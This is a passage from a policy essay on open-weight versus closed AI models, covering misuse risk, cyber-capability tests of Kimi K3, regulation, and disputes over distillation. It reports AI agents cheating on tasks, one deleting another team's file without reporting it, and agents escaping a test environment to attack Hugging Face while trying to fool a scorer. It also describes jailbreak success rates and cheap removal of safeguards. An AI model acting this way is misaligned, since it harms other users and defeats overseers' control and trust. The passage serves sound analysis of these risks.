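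This argument is persuasive about phishing and propaganda, where the writing was never the hard part. It also corrects the common mistake of treating every successful jailbreak as proof that a product is unsafe for ordinary people. But it overlooks groups that could never train a leading model but could do much more damage with one. Narayanan and colleagues assume that scammers and terrorists don't need state-of-the-art capabilities, which becomes less safe to assume as models learn to carry out long technical tasks by themselves. The point about casual users has also weakened, because other people now publish versions of open models without refusals, so a teenager no longer needs to modify the model.

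Closed access has three advantages against attackers who depend on other people's models, one of which is delay. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, but the assessment is the institute's. The value of the delay depends on how quickly organizations repair their systems.

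The other two are monitoring and the power to revoke access. *AI safety is not a model property*, a later essay that Narayanan co-wrote, accepts that monitoring is a notable potential advantage of closed models. A phishing email looks like any other email, and the malicious part is usually on the web page it links to, so a model has no good way to decide whether to write it. But an investigator can compare hundreds of past requests from one account with an actual attack. Fear of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people. The essay adds that there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it. OpenAI's work with Microsoft against state-backed hackers was one of the few public examples.

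Use of open-weight models can still be partly monitored, because many people reach them through hosting companies. The essay proposes that every host, of open and closed models alike, should meet standards for detecting and reporting misuse. That would cover much ordinary use but not people who run their own copies, and anyone planning a serious crime has a good reason to do that.

### Marginal risk, one threat at a time

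In 2024, Kapoor and many co-authors published a framework for assessing marginal risk. It takes account of existing defences, and the assessed risk can differ for each kind of misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* summarizes the results as showing that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically but substantial for creating intimate images of people without their consent.

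The second finding may surprise readers because the debate is mostly about biological weapons. An image generator can't detect whether the person in a picture has consented, so the only way to prevent nonconsensual nudes is to refuse all nudes. Many developers think this is a sensible tradeoff, and they can try to enforce the refusal on a closed model but not on an open one.

The finding about software is from 2024 and needs checking against newer models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, then the latest model from China's Moonshot AI. Moonshot had made the model available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

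In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for such work in June. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models managed this in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

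The marginal risk of publishing K3 depends on what the attacker could otherwise use. Someone who can reliably jailbreak a leading closed model gains almost nothing from it, but someone who was limited to open models gets a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, including an occasional complete success. The second group must be larger if closed models' safeguards work at all, so the marginal risk was harder to dismiss than it had been for gpt-oss, which scored zero on its simulated networks a year earlier, though in different tests.

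The simulation doesn't show how many real break-ins would follow, because its network had no defenders, set off no alarms when the model behaved clumsily and contained a deliberately built route to the goal. The same model can also help a small company find its own security weaknesses. Neither test measures this benefit, but anyone deciding whether to publish the model would have to consider it.

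### Openness or lack of effort?

Kimi K3's safeguards were intact but did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. Other Chinese models have also done badly. An article in Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and says that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Its author wants the United States to take direct action against China's AI developers, so this is an advocate's summary of a US government agency's work. In November 2025 CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Weak safeguards matter more in leading Chinese models than in obscure ones.

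These results are better evidence about how much work the developers put into safeguards than evidence against open weights. A model that complies with every harmful request at release has a different fault from one whose good safeguards someone later removes. DeepSeek could have trained its model to refuse more harmful requests before publishing it, which would have protected at least the people who use it unmodified.

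The best way to separate the effect of openness from the effect of a developer's effort on safeguards is to compare an open and a closed model from the same developer. The gpt-oss study allows a rough comparison. On its cybersecurity tests, the open model never refused, and the closed o3 refused 0.7% of the time. OpenAI evidently hadn't trained either model to refuse tasks like these. Keeping o3 closed made hardly any difference to its refusals, though it did let OpenAI monitor how people used the model.

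The safeguards of closed models also vary a great deal. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four of these models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to bypass them, but that less than $300 was enough to defeat those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For an attacker with $300, Grok 4.5 was not very different from an open-weight model. Grok 4.5's developer could still detect the abuse and repair the weakness, but that is an advantage only if it does so.

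When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. Customers use versions with those safeguards on, so the comparison doesn't show which models were safer in ordinary use. FAR.AI's results suggest that the safeguards around American models range from strong to poor, so whether a model is closed is not a useful measure of its safety by itself.

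### The range among closed models

A newer set of tests covers many more models. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 safety benchmarks. The benchmark that attracted the most attention measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

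Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, which is worse than the best closed models but better than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 (50.9%). Gemini 4 Neon, another closed Google model, cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so the gap between Google's closed models is almost as wide as the gap across the whole field. Public access to the weights can't explain Google's gap, because both of its models are closed.

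The exact ranking is uncertain because the test has only 25 scenarios, and the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Low scores may not carry over to other tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of hacking tests tried to get around the rules. An attack can also happen without the developer publishing any weights. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer.

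Cheating also differs from harmful output, since an agent that deletes another team's file does something its user didn't want, while a model that explains how to spy on a partner does what its user asked. A developer could greatly reduce cheating without affecting harmful output. The usual argument for withholding weights concerns only harmful output, because few people would bother to modify a model so that it cheats them.

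Gray Swan tests misuse separately, by measuring how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Closed model | Cheating, share of runs | Chemical misuse, success per attempt | Biological misuse, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models rank in the same order on each test, but the gaps between them are much smaller for misuse. Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra, but a biological jailbreak was only about twice as likely to work on Neon.

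Even these low rates can give an attacker a good chance of success over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have a 77% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and people differ in skill. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a range of models, and about three quarters of the participants never succeeded. But persistence clearly helps, and Faisal reports that the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

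A closed developer's control over access is most useful against attacks that take many attempts. An attacker who needs 50 attempts will usually send the company dozens of suspicious requests before one works, and the company can close the account first. Gray Swan's figures measure whether the model complies. They don't show how often companies close accounts in time, and an attacker's chances in practice also depend on how quickly someone at the company notices.

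## Laws and official reports: who carries the cost of required safeguards

The developer of a closed model can ban people who misuse it, but in mid-2023 no American or European law specifically required developers to do so, or to train their models to refuse anything. In May of that year, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. In July, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed binding safety standards for the most capable models and suggested licences as one way to enforce them. To critics, the leading companies seemed to be asking the government to protect their lead.

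### Licensing, for and against

The best case for licensing rested on three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably make a released model safe, and models spread quickly once someone copies, steals or publishes them. Punishing harm afterwards may therefore be too late. A licence would require the developer to show its test results before releasing the model.

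Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, replied within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can guarantee against misuse. He argued that the only way to prevent misuse would be to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the companies would still have the full version, and their lead would grow because they could retune it, study its weights and use it to build the next one. Competitors would need permission from a licensing board, which incumbents would have every reason to influence, and this requirement would not stop anyone who stole a model. Howard preferred to regulate risky uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models.

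Howard was right that a licence is one more obstacle for a newcomer, but some of his supporting claims are in tension. He said that volunteers could train large models together on gaming computers, and that thousands of companies could afford the roughly $100 million to train their own. If so, licensing would not leave the technology with a handful of firms, though it could still keep out small developers who obey the law. Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That became harder to believe after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which a law limited to products in customers' hands would not have covered.

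### Five texts, and no duty to use safety tuning

Neither the United States nor the European Union went on to require licenses for AI models. The table compares five documents that officials wrote instead. Reliable figures for compliance costs are scarce, so the last column lists only the main expenses.

| Text | What it asks for | Who is covered | Can an open-weight developer comply? | Main expenses |
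|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Government monitoring of open models | No developer | Nothing to comply with | None |
| SB 1047, California, vetoed September 2024 | Safety plan, tests, yearly outside audit, reasonable care against catastrophic harm | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Only if the model stays acceptably safe after others modify it | Testing, audits, legal liability |
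| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework and reports, notice of serious incidents | Developers who use over 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes | Staff time, mostly for work that large laboratories already do |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above 10^25 operations, also tests and risk reduction | Providers of such models on the EU market | Yes, with fewer duties below 10^25 operations; harder above | Paperwork below the line, a testing and security team above it |
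| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Six firms that signed | Probably | Auditors and staff |

None of these laws and reports requires safety tuning. The EU law comes closest, because providers of the largest models must document any alignment work they have done, but they may reduce risks in other ways. A newcomer therefore doesn't need to buy a million human ratings to satisfy any of them.

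OpenAI sent its 2024 defence of closed models to an inquiry run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. The agency looked at the marginal risk of open weights and found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later.

SB 1047 would have been hardest on open-weight developers. The bill, by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care over copies of their models that other people had modified, unless the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Removing safety tuning costs far less than that, so a developer could not have relied on its model's refusals to meet the duty. It would have had to show that the model was not unreasonably dangerous without them, as OpenAI later tried to do for gpt-oss. The developer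 of a moderately capable open model could have shown this, but the developer of one that gave real help with a biological attack probably could not, however much it spent. This is consistent with the safety claim, because the burden would have increased with the risk, and also with the entrenchment claim, because the most dangerous models would have been reserved for closed developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. His objection fits poorly with the entrenchment claim, because he was faulting the bill for sparing small developers.

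A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Each company writes its own, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published such documents before the law existed, so these duties do follow what large firms already did. But a developer with revenue below $500 million needs no framework. If it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it must publish a shorter report and tell the state about serious incidents.

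A federal draft of June 2026 would require audits every six months for developers above the same revenue threshold, according to youraireference.pages.dev's *Congress unveils 269 page Great American AI Act* (2026). SB 53 itself may not last, because another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override it along with laws in New York and Illinois, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

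A threshold set in computing operations exempts fewer firms over time than one set in revenue. An Nvidia H100 chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, would need 6.9 million hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. At the $2.49 an hour used earlier, that would cost about $17 million, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would cost about $173 million. A well-funded start-up could cross the EU's threshold long before it had a large company's legal department, and smaller firms will cross it too as computing gets cheaper.

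Below that line, the EU law excuses open-source developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude developers who charge for the model. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Above the line, the exemption ends, and developers must test the model against attackers, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report incidents. Reducing risks is much harder after the weights have been released. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it could exceed a small developer's yearly revenue.

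The White House Accord imposes no fines. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that audit reports go to each company's own board and that no public authority receives them or can punish a breach.

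The Accord is not a barrier to entry for now, because newcomers can ignore it. That could change if Congress used it as a template and applied duties designed for six very large companies to everyone else. Görgen also describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a private standards body that would decide, among other things, how developers report incidents. If customers or regulators came to expect its standards, smaller developers would have to meet rules they had no part in writing. The body has not launched yet, but the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

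### A small firm under the EU rule

Suppose a firm with eight employees wants a chatbot to answer job applicants' questions. It downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and tunes it on 100 million tokens of sample conversations and preference pairs. Does this make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model, with a provider's duties?

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it is only if its tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives:

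- Original training: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations
- One third of that: 9.6 × 10^23 operations
- The firm's tuning: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 operations

The firm has used one fifty-thousandth of its allowance. On the same assumptions about chips and prices, the tuning cost about $33, and the firm could spend about $1.7 million before it became a provider. Reinforcement learning would add the cost of generating answers, but even a hundredfold increase in the total would leave the firm far below the limit. DeepSeek's tuning of R1 cost about 5% as much as its base model, so an outsider who repeated all of that tuning would probably also stay under the one-third limit.

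The firm does have duties as the maker of a product, including telling applicants that they are talking to an AI. If it also used the model to rank them, it would fall under the Act's much heavier rules for high-risk systems. Those rules depend on how the firm uses the model, which is roughly the approach Howard wanted.

However, the limit also exempts someone who spends $33 on removing the model's refusals. That person doesn't become a provider, so they have no provider's duty to restore the safeguards. The rule protects small firms well, but it doesn't cover the cheap modification that is central to the case against open weights.

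### What would count as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues set two conditions for regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The policy must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. A law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture if it serves the public interest, and neither is a bad law that officials devised without industry influence. Both weak and strict rules can count as capture.

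The researchers interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, but most did not think that companies had captured US policy yet. Only three talked about companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said that AI developers had not yet commercialized their products successfully, so they weren't aiming to use regulation to keep out competitors. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs billions.

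In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence. Companies set the agenda when they decide which risks officials discuss or offer their own practices as the default standard. A former congressional staffer described the form that matters most for entrenchment, in which a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

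The sample was small and recruited partly through referrals, and the interviews record expert opinion about influence rather than measuring it. One doubter's reason also no longer holds, since by Görgen's account Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in September 2026. Still, the interviews help correct the usual story about moats. SB 53 partly fits the staffer's description, but its revenue threshold exempts many of the competitors that would have had the most to catch up on. The Accord looks more like what most interviewees feared, weak rules that suit the companies they cover. It would count as capture if stronger rules would have served the public better and the companies' influence prevented them.

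Large developers have also often fought safety laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 little more than a year after Altman had asked for licences, and Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic sought changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A White House draft of May 2026 proposed a 90-day government review of new models. The order Trump signed allowed only 30 days, after what PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls industry pushback.

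Companies would have less reason to resist strict rules if they expected those rules to protect them. But their resistance doesn't prove that the rules would be harmless to newcomers, because a law can cost every developer something and cost small ones proportionately more. Accusations of capture also need scepticism. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some, since they often come from companies and investors who stand to benefit from making them.

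### Alignment as an argument against regulation

Companies might also use safety techniques to prevent strict laws. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that open releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques help to steer governments towards voluntary standards that industry controls. In their view, a technique can protect people and also serve as a lobbying tool.

They are most convincing about evaluations. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature to base laws on. In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic called the early state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Both descriptions can be true of a young field, but together they always favour voluntary rules.

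The evidence about RLHF-style tuning is weaker. Yew and Judge argue that presenting methods such as Constitutional AI as models supervising other models hides the people who do the data work and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong. Their main example is the European Parliament's archive unit, which wrote that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a model follows its rules. Tuning can make a model more likely to follow rules but can't guarantee it, so the example does show officials mistaking one for the other. But an archive unit doesn't write AI law, and none of the five texts lets a developer substitute alignment for the tests, reports or audits it requires.

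Yew and Judge also note that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and that the final law exempts many open-source AI systems. This exemption is separate from the one for general-purpose models. It also benefits small open developers, so a large company's lobbying doesn't always hurt its smaller rivals.

### Permission to slow down together

A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 bears more directly on incumbents' power. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about serious AI risks or agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or testing of AI. The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of control over an AI system, and the theft or distillation of models by China and certain other countries.

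Suppose two laboratories each have a model that can break into company networks, and each wants three more months to train and test its safeguards. Neither wants to wait alone and lose customers. If they agree to wait together, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output, even if the delay makes the public safer. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that company lawyers are wary even of conversations between researchers, and that government guidance would not stop private lawsuits. The article supports a bill that its authors helped to shape; they had developed a similar proposal and advised the sponsors. They stress that the bill would give small developers the same protection as large ones.

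The bill has real safeguards. Companies that invoke the exemption must prove that they acted in good faith and that other motives played at most an insubstantial part. They must also notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated delay.

But its protection for competitors is weaker than the sponsors suggest. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that stays illegal. In the U.S. Senate bill itself, the clause keeping such conduct illegal covers only information sharing, not agreements to delay or limit AI. A price-fixing deal would fail the test of motive anyway, but a boycott is a harder case. Several closed developers and cloud companies could agree not to host a rival's open-weight model because anyone can remove its safeguards. The agreement would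 limit the deployment of AI, its stated purpose would be security, and the bill doesn't confine such agreements to the participants' own models. A court might still find that commercial motives were substantial, but the rival would have to sue to find out.

The rival might also struggle to learn what the companies had agreed to, because their notice to the Justice Department would be secret. The bill sets no waiting period after the notice and no limit on how long a delay may last. Once the companies have proved their good faith and purpose, the attorney general can stop them only by showing that the agreement would probably increase security risks overall, not by showing that it would harm competition.

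The bill has support from both industry and safety advocates. Senator Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), lists Google among the supporters, alongside safety groups such as Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

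### Open weights in return

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a condition on the antitrust exemption in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Laboratories that claimed the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and impossible to plan around. With regular releases, competing hosts could offer American models at close to the cost of computing.

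This addresses entrenchment more directly than any of the laws, because companies that gained the right to cooperate would have to supply their own competitors. Much would depend on the evaluators, who would need to test each model with its safety tuning removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If they were too strict, the companies would keep the exemption without publishing any models. Evaluators who were too lenient would allow the release of a dangerous model that could not be recalled.

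The companies might also turn the offer down. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts think existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation. If they are right, a company would have to give away a valuable model for an exemption it hardly needs. A start-up whose only product is one closed model would give up far more than Google for the same exemption, unless Congress spared small firms as California did.

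## The 2026 dispute over Kimi K3, copying from closed models and the open-weights letter

In the summer of 2026, the dispute over open weights became overtly commercial. In less than seven weeks, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of copying its models, and a government order took two of Anthropic's models offline. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI then announced an open-weight model close to the leading American models, and much of the American technology industry signed a letter against restricting open-weight models.

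### From Anthropic's letter to Amodei's post

Anthropic made its accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to a news item on the stock exchange operator Euronext's website, the company said people affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress for tighter export controls on chips, and clearer antitrust rules so that American laboratories could share information about such campaigns. Anthropic had complained in February about DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, alleging more than 16 million exchanges, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

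Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Independent rankings placed it between first and third, though Moonshot said it still trailed the strongest closed models, as Lawfare noted. Within three days, demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

The launch revived old plans in Washington. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several that officials had considered in 2025. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Another was an executive order making American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who opposed regulation had blocked these plans, but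 some of those officials had since left. An anonymous source close to the administration also told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies proposed a way to ban open models. This claim rests on one source, and "or their allies" could include many people.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert copying on an industrial scale. But Kratsios also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that distinguishing it from covert copying would let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

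Two days later 25 companies and organizations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, and OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend. The programmer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories as of 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights.

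### How to copy a model through its answers

A developer that distils a closed model never sees its weights, so it has to train its own model, the student, on text from the other, the teacher:

1. It collects prompts, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
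4. It trains the student to make the remaining answers more likely.

The loss to minimise in the last step is

L(π_student) = −E[log π_student(y|x)],

where y is a stored answer to prompt x and the average E runs over the whole collection. If the developer keeps every answer, this loss equals a constant plus KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student). The student therefore moves towards the teacher, but directly only on the kinds of prompts that somebody collected.

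The teacher can also judge pairs of the student's answers, which produces preference data for RLHF-style tuning. Ai2 did this openly when it had GPT-4o rate answers for Tülu 3. Much of what Anthropic complains about is technically the same procedure, carried out through false accounts.

Distillation is very good at transferring tuned behaviour, such as the teacher model's tone, the layout of its answers, its habits in using tools and its steps in solving a problem. It is less good at supplying broad knowledge. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of answers, the total would be about 29 billion tokens, while pretraining a large model takes trillions. A company with that data would still need a strong base model and the chips to train it. The chatbots of 2023 that sounded like ChatGPT without matching its abilities had the same limitation. Amodei says distillation can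 bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal.

Distillation matters to the entrenchment claim mostly as a way around the cost of tuning. A rival can train on a tuned model's outputs instead of paying for hired raters, expert-written problems and many failed experiments.

### How good is the evidence?

The figures in the June letter are plausible. They average about 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, but only about 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might produce. This would explain why a campaign of that size could run for weeks. Anthropic can count the exchanges in its own logs, but it has to infer who controlled the accounts and can't see what those people did with the answers.

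In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), backed the accusations in a joint advisory. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, switched routes when a developer blocked one, and tried to extract the models' reasoning.

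The agencies don't sell AI models and have sources that Anthropic lacks, which makes the attribution considerably stronger. But they serve a government whose officials had already announced the conclusion. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and said that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

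It is harder to establish how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". In its published account of R1, DeepSeek instead credits reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Both could be partly right, since the agencies say copied answers went into R1 and its base model, V3.

Moonshot would also have had little time to copy Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports the allegation that Moonshot targeted the model on a large scale, but Fable 5 was offline for 19 of the 34 days before K3's launch. This doesn't refute Kratsios, because Moonshot could have gathered its data earlier and the final tuning of a model can be quick. But the timing suggests that most of K3's abilities came from elsewhere, perhaps partly from older Claude models.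 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

### Do copies lose their safeguards?

A common argument against covert distillation is that the student model gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This is certainly true of safeguards outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and the power to close an account, because the student can't learn them from the teacher's answers.

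Refusals are different because they are answers too. If the copier collects only programming tasks, the data won't include Claude declining the request for help with secretly reading a partner's messages, so nothing in it directly teaches the student to decline. The result is the same if the copier collects refusals but discards them as failed answers. But a copier who includes several thousand harmful requests and keeps the refusals can teach the student to refuse much as it teaches anything else. The copier can also add its own safety tuning afterwards, as DeepSeek did for R1.

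So the developer copying a model decides how much of its safety tuning survives. K3 attempted all the attacks in the British and American government tests, but that result would fit equally well if its developer had never put much effort into refusals, whatever the source of its training data. A proper test would tune the same base model on two sets of Claude's answers, one with refusals and one without, and count the harmful replies from each resulting model.

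Whether an open-weight model inherited its refusals would matter mainly to casual users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars of computing, so inherited refusals wouldn't stop anyone willing to pay that.

### Why developers forbid competitors to use their outputs

Anthropic says the three companies it accused in February broke its terms of service. Leading closed developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they pay for. Such a rule could be justified on three grounds, each of which would support a somewhat different version of it.

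Safety would justify a ban on using the outputs to train any dangerous model, along with checks on who is buying in bulk. A ban on training competing models goes further than safety justifies, because it stops a careful competitor from building a well-protected assistant, yet it may allow a customer to train a careless model for some unrelated purpose. The safety case is stronger for the regional restrictions that the Chinese companies allegedly evaded, because those limit who gets the capability.

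Recovering investment is a better fit. At the $15 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for K3, 29 billion tokens would cost about $430,000. That would cover the computing behind the answers but almost none of the research that made them good. If competitors can always buy the results so cheaply, companies may spend less on producing them. This argument is respectable and resembles the one for patents, but patents expire and their owners can license them. A developer that only wanted its money back could sell a training licence at a higher price.

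A flat prohibition on distillation also excludes rivals, whatever its purpose. It affects honest rivals most, because a university or a small American company will usually read the contract and obey it, while a company with 25,000 false accounts evidently won't. The open-weights letter asks policymakers to reserve "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful extraction and to leave ordinary distillation alone.

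Anthropic is in an awkward position to object to copying on the ground of investment, because it had settled a copyright suit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that critics raised the settlement. In February, the headline of Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) had already included the joke "How the turn tables". Any hypocrisy here weakens the claim that learning from other people's work without permission is always theft, though it wouldn't make Anthropic's complaint false.

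Moonshot protects its investment too. Willison (2026) points out that K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Publishing the weights had given customers a choice of host but had not yet started a price war among the hosts.

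### What Amodei proposed

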